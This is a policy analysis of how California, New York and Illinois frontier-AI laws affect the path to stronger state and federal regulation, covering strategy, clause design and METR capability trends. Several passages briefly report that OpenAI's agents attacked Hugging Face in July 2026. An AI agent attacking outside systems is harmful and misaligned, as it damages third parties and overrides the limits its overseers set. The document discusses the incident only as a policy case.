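Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but that is weak evidence of voters' views on AI. Most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, which suggests a bad year for Republicans more than a verdict on AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local contests. In the NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but the question did not separate the two. The clearest results of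 the night concerned only data centres, with voters going against the industry on 40 of 41 local measures. Data centres raise worries about electricity and land, which have little to do with biological weapons or loss of control.

### Have the states made strong federal law more likely?

State activity has so far probably raised the chance of a strong federal law, and the best evidence is the content of the federal proposals. In 2025 Congress was choosing between state rules and no rules. A year later, the sponsors of the leading bill were offering audits, licensed evaluators and a power to suspend models, all based on definitions that California's legislators wrote. The bill partly matches the prediction that Congress would turn a weak state template into a national ceiling. It includes the ceiling but sets a much higher standard than the template did.

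State laws also gave Congress something to offer developers, who have little reason to ask for a single national rulebook if no state has passed a law. Once three large states had passed laws, developers had a reason to accept federal duties in return for uniform rules, and advocates had existing protections to defend. That defence worked in the seven weeks between the June draft and the July bill, when the sponsors narrowed the preemption after groups objected to losing state law.

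Other events also pushed toward a federal law. The White House softened its opposition to oversight after Claude Mythos Preview showed in April what new models could do to ordinary software, and the Hugging Face attack in July became an obvious example for every later proposal. These events could have created demand for a federal law without the states, but they do not explain why the June draft, written before the attack, so closely resembled SB 53. The states' influence is therefore clearer in the design of the federal bills than in the decision to take them up.

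Organised opposition has had less effect than its budget suggested, at least in Washington. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear Leading the Future less after its losses, and predicts that a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption, will pass early in 2027. That forecast may be too confident. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) wrote in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the new majority had won with "little consensus" and would probably split over AI.

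A federal bill also needs either the president's signature or enough votes to override his veto. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might reach 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, which lets 41 senators block most bills. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Trump has spent more than a year trying to remove state AI laws, so preemption is the concession most likely to win his signature. Democrats who want strict federal rules may therefore have to decide how much state authority to give up for them.

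## Which order of rules, and which provisions, keep stronger law possible?

The clauses that sponsors write into state AI bills may matter more for later law than which rules they propose first. California and New York now have nearly the same transparency law for frontier AI, but only New York's lets an agency add reporting rules and makes developers pay for the staff to do it.

People who want strong law on catastrophic risk have four broad options. They can start with developer transparency and add audits later, start with sectoral rules, start with a strong frontier-risk bill and accept a weaker one if they have to, or keep a bill ready until an incident makes it possible to pass.

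### Transparency first, audits later

The main argument for starting with transparency is that legislators know too little about frontier models to write good detailed rules. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the final report of Governor Newsom's expert group, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) describe "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry and expect disclosure to help future policymakers as well as consumers. The American Enterprise Institute takes a similar view. Anthropic has followed this order, supporting California's transparency law, SB 53, in 2025 and Illinois's audit law in 2026.

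Transparency laws may also be more likely to survive in court, and legislators can only build on a law that survives. The law firm Akerman says judges tend to be lenient with laws that make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", and thinks the Illinois act could pass that test. Colorado's 2024 act was more open to challenge, because xAI could argue that the act's definition of discrimination forced developers to take sides in a political dispute.

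This strategy is weakest if the disclosures leave out information the next legislature would need. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how that can happen even when a company cooperates. Anthropic let METR, an independent evaluator, study internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The three state laws also let developers redact what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can.

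Bommasani and colleagues also offer less support for transparency alone than their influence on SB 53 suggests. They presented their principles as a package that included independent evaluation. They also warned that early governance choices "can create enduring path dependencies", which is a reason not to assume that lawmakers will add audits later.

### A strong bill first

A sponsor who starts with a strong bill may get more in the compromise. Governor Hochul complained that New York's RAISE Act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final law dropped the bill's ban on unsafe releases, but it kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and gained an office with power to write rules. Scott Wiener in California and Alex Bores and Andrew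 Gounardes in New York all started with a strong bill and accepted a weaker one, whether or not they had planned to.

A strong bill may be vetoed, as SB 1047 was. Weakening a bill can also remove useful clauses that get less attention than the main dispute. MultiState notes that the original RAISE Act would have let New York's attorney general read developers' unredacted safety protocols. The final text has no equivalent clause, although such access had little to do with the argument over banning releases.

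### Sectoral rules first

Rules for chatbots or health care often face few organised opponents, so legislators can pass them while a frontier bill is stuck. The parents and consumer groups who support these rules mostly want protection from the harm each rule addresses, so few people advocate passing them first as a route to frontier regulation. The closest example is Senator James Maroney's work in Connecticut, where the narrow rules the state enacted in 2026 included protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

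But sectoral laws do little to prepare for a frontier law. An official who checks whether a therapy chatbot identifies itself doesn't learn how to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The definitions don't carry over either, and the two kinds of law mostly regulate different companies. Some benefits could carry over, such as technical staff in an attorney general's office, but a frontier law would provide those more directly.

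### Waiting for an incident

A *policy window* is the political scientist John Kingdon's term for a brief period when a proposal can suddenly pass. Disasters and scandals often open one, as the Bhopal gas leak and the ChoicePoint breach did. A sponsor who already has a finished bill can act before public attention moves on, and is less likely to make hasty drafting mistakes.

This strategy is hard to advocate openly because it means accepting the harm first. Bommasani and colleagues warn that some harms from AI could be irreversible, and argue that evidence for policy should include modelling and testing as well as damage already done.

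The legislative calendar also limits the value of having a bill prepared. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, most legislatures had adjourned or were about to. California's was still in session, but OpenAI asked for a stricter law only ten days before the session ended. Elsewhere, even a perfect bill would have had to wait until January. A prepared bill is therefore most useful as a supplement to another strategy. For example, a state with a transparency law could keep amendments ready to close the gaps its critics have already found.

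### Clauses that make a law easier to strengthen

The table gives an example of each kind of clause from the three frontier laws. The wording comes from AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Provision | State law | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | New York RAISE Act | A yearly report with "recommended updates to this article, if any" |
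| Power to update thresholds | None; California's SB 53 provides only for advice | A department "shall make recommendations about whether and how to update" definitions |
| Duties that start on a later date | Illinois SB 315 | Audits "beginning on January 1, 2028", or later for a newly covered company |
| Incident reports that reach legislators | California SB 53 | A yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information about critical safety incidents" |
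| Funded state staff | Illinois SB 315 | The agency "shall charge and collect fees from large frontier developers" |
| Requirements triggered by measured capabilities | California SB 53, in a weak form | Plans must cover "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" |

California's scheduled review is narrower than New York's or Illinois's. It covers only which models and developers fall under the law, not the definition of a reportable incident, which failed in the Hugging Face case. California's Department of Technology must report by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists no end date. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, and both can recommend changes to any part of their state's law.

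Who does the review also matters. Illinois gave the job to its emergency management agency, in consultation with the attorney general. A separate Illinois bill, the *AI Safety Measures Act* (SB 3312), would have had the state's Department of Innovation and Technology, which probably knows more about computing, recommend changes to definitions and standards. The Senate sent that bill back to its Assignments Committee in May 2026.

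Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to be able to adapt thresholds over time and, if necessary, replace the measure they use. None of the three laws lets an agency do this, though SB 1047 would have. New York's rule-making office "may consider" further reporting or publication requirements, such as follow-up information after an incident. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the office's authority broad, but a developer could argue in court that the office may only consider such requirements, not impose them. Even if the office can impose them, the clause covers information, so the office probably could not order audits.

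A delayed start can make a strict duty easier to pass. Akerman reports that the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed Illinois's audit requirement because the state lacked "the necessary infrastructure, standards, or qualified evaluators". Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, pointed to large accounting firms entering the field. The requirement takes effect about 18 months after the governor's signature, so even if the state lacked these things when the bill was debated, they could be in place by then.

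The trade association wanted Illinois to study audits before requiring them, as Virginia and Connecticut had chosen to do. Virginia's SB 384 requires officials to evaluate whether a system of independent verification organisations would be feasible, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). A study may take as long as a delayed requirement, but supporters of audits must then pass another bill to require them. In Illinois, audits will start after the delay unless opponents pass a bill to stop them.

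Colorado's opponents managed that with the 2024 act. Illinois's audits are less vulnerable, since no House member voted against them and the governor supported them. But legislators will finish their 2027 session before the audits begin, and Akerman expects any serious court challenge in the second half of that year.

Incident reports help legislators write the next bill only if they show what went wrong. California's yearly report will not identify companies, and with perhaps a dozen developers covered, by Akerman's estimate, it may contain very little. State officials may also send individual reports to the legislature, which would be more useful, but they must first "strongly consider" trade secrets and security. New York has a better rule on who receives the yearly report. The report must go to the minority leaders of both chambers and the senior minority members of two committees, so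 the majority cannot withhold it from them.

DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports from Illinois's audits. An official who wants to recommend a stricter law may therefore have to rely on the version the company publishes.

Fees give the staff who read these documents more secure funding. New York and Illinois both divide the cost of running the law among the largest developers, and Illinois can also recover deficits from earlier years. SB 53 has no such fee, and its plan for a public computing cluster depends on a later budget decision. Researchers studying sequencing in climate policy found that expert agencies made stricter rules easier to adopt, so secure funding for staff is a practical advantage for New York and Illinois.

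All three laws require large developers to define the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and to say what they will do when a model has them. But each developer chooses its own threshold and response. A stronger law could set the threshold and require action, such as an audit, when a model reaches it. A capability threshold would track danger more closely than one based on training compute, as long as the state could measure the capability reliably.

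METR's *time horizon* shows how hard the measurement can be. It is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a law required an audit at 24 hours, a model measured at that level might really be at 10 hours or at 55. Legislators might accept that much error in deciding when audits start, but probably not in deciding whether a company may release a model.

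### Clauses that can hold a weak rule in place

A *safe harbour* protects a company that meets a stated condition. Under SB 53, a developer "shall be deemed in compliance" with the duty to publish a transparency report if it includes the required information in a system card, a document that many companies already publish with a new model. This saves duplicate paperwork, but it also makes current industry practice the way companies comply. A sponsor who later wants a standard format would have to take away an option companies already rely on.

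A safe harbour can also depend on rules made elsewhere. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat some developers as having met one of the bill's duties if they accepted safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act, or made a suitable agreement with a federal agency. Illinois's rules would become stricter or weaker when the EU or the federal government changed theirs, without a vote in Illinois.

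Bans on local rules matter less, but they can still block stronger law. Illinois declares the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", so a city such as Chicago could not test a stronger rule if the state legislature stopped acting. California's ban is narrower and covers only local rules on how developers manage catastrophic risk.

California, New York and Illinois differ in how much of their law a future federal standard could replace. California and New York would let a developer follow a federal rule in place of only their incident-reporting rules. Illinois sets a stricter condition, that the federal rule require independent audits, but would let a rule that qualifies replace the whole act, to the extent that the developer complies with that rule.

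These clauses should not stop a state from strengthening its own law. Suppose California recognises a federal rule that gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and then cuts its own deadline to three days. The federal rule would probably no longer be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, so the state would have to withdraw its recognition. All three states also treat a breach of the recognised federal rule as a breach of state law. Akerman points out that Illinois could therefore enforce federal requirements that the federal government had chosen to ignore. New York's office would still get a copy of every report a developer sent to federal authorities instead of a state report.

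A less noticeable clause in SB 53 may do more to keep the law from being strengthened. When the Department of Technology recommends new definitions, it must match any definitions in federal law as far as this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. If Congress or a federal agency chose a threshold so high that it excluded some dangerous models, the department would be under pressure to recommend the same one, even if federal law left California free to choose another.

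### How much time does a gradual approach cost?

The strongest objection to starting with transparency is that AI may change too much before the stronger rules take effect. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, about 27 months later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update from November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that rate held throughout, time horizons would double 27 ÷ 3.6 = 7.5 times between the two dates, and the tasks AI can do would become about 180 times longer.

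In March 2025, models could complete tasks that take a person about an hour, and by November 2026 they could complete tasks of up to 27 hours. At the same rate, they would reach roughly 350 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work, by the time the audits begin. Legislators wrote the audit rules in the spring of 2026, so the rules would apply to much more capable systems than the ones they knew.

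The trend is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler's corrections changed the doubling time by less than 10%, which would mean about seven to eight doublings. But people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, a possible bias that remained untested. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that doublings are not equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

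It is more doubtful that the trend describes ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with companies' data on their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure had also grown much more slowly than the trend predicted. If real capability took twice as long to double as the trend predicts, tasks would still become about 13 times longer over the 27 months, a large change for a law to keep up with.

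METR mostly measures work on software, so AI models completing longer tasks does not mean that danger has grown in proportion. Parts of a transparency law also change with the technology, because developers must review their safety plans every year. The parts only legislators can change, such as the computing threshold and the definition of an incident, will become outdated fastest.

The objection also assumes that a stronger first law was possible. SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026, two years before Illinois, but Newsom vetoed it. California then took another year to enact SB 53. At METR's current rate, the delays compare as follows.

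| Interval | Length | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047 to signing of SB 53 | 12 months | 3.3 |
| Signing of SB 53 to signing of Illinois's SB 315 | 9 months | 2.5 |
| Signing of SB 315 to start of its audit duty | 18 months | 5 |

The year's delay after the veto was only partly due to aiming high, because Newsom's expert group did its work in that time and a modest bill might also have failed in 2024. But the delay means a strong first bill can take as long as a gradual approach. Keeping audits in SB 53 would not have been faster either, because the July 2025 version would have started them in 2030, two years later than in Illinois.

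Two-thirds of the 27 months comes from the late start date in Illinois's law, and a third from the time between the two laws. A strong first bill would also have needed a delay, since auditors have to be hired and trained. SB 1047 allowed 15 months. Useful results will also take longer than the table shows, because Illinois's duty to publish and follow a safety plan starts on the same day as the audit duty. An audit covering a full year under the law could not appear before 2029.

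Legislators could shorten the wait and keep the gradual approach by starting audits on a fixed date or when a developer's model reaches a stated capability, whichever comes first. None of the three states has such a clause. If the clause measured capability by METR's time horizon, an error of the size ErnestScribbler describes would start the audits about four months too early or too late, which is small compared with an 18-month delay.
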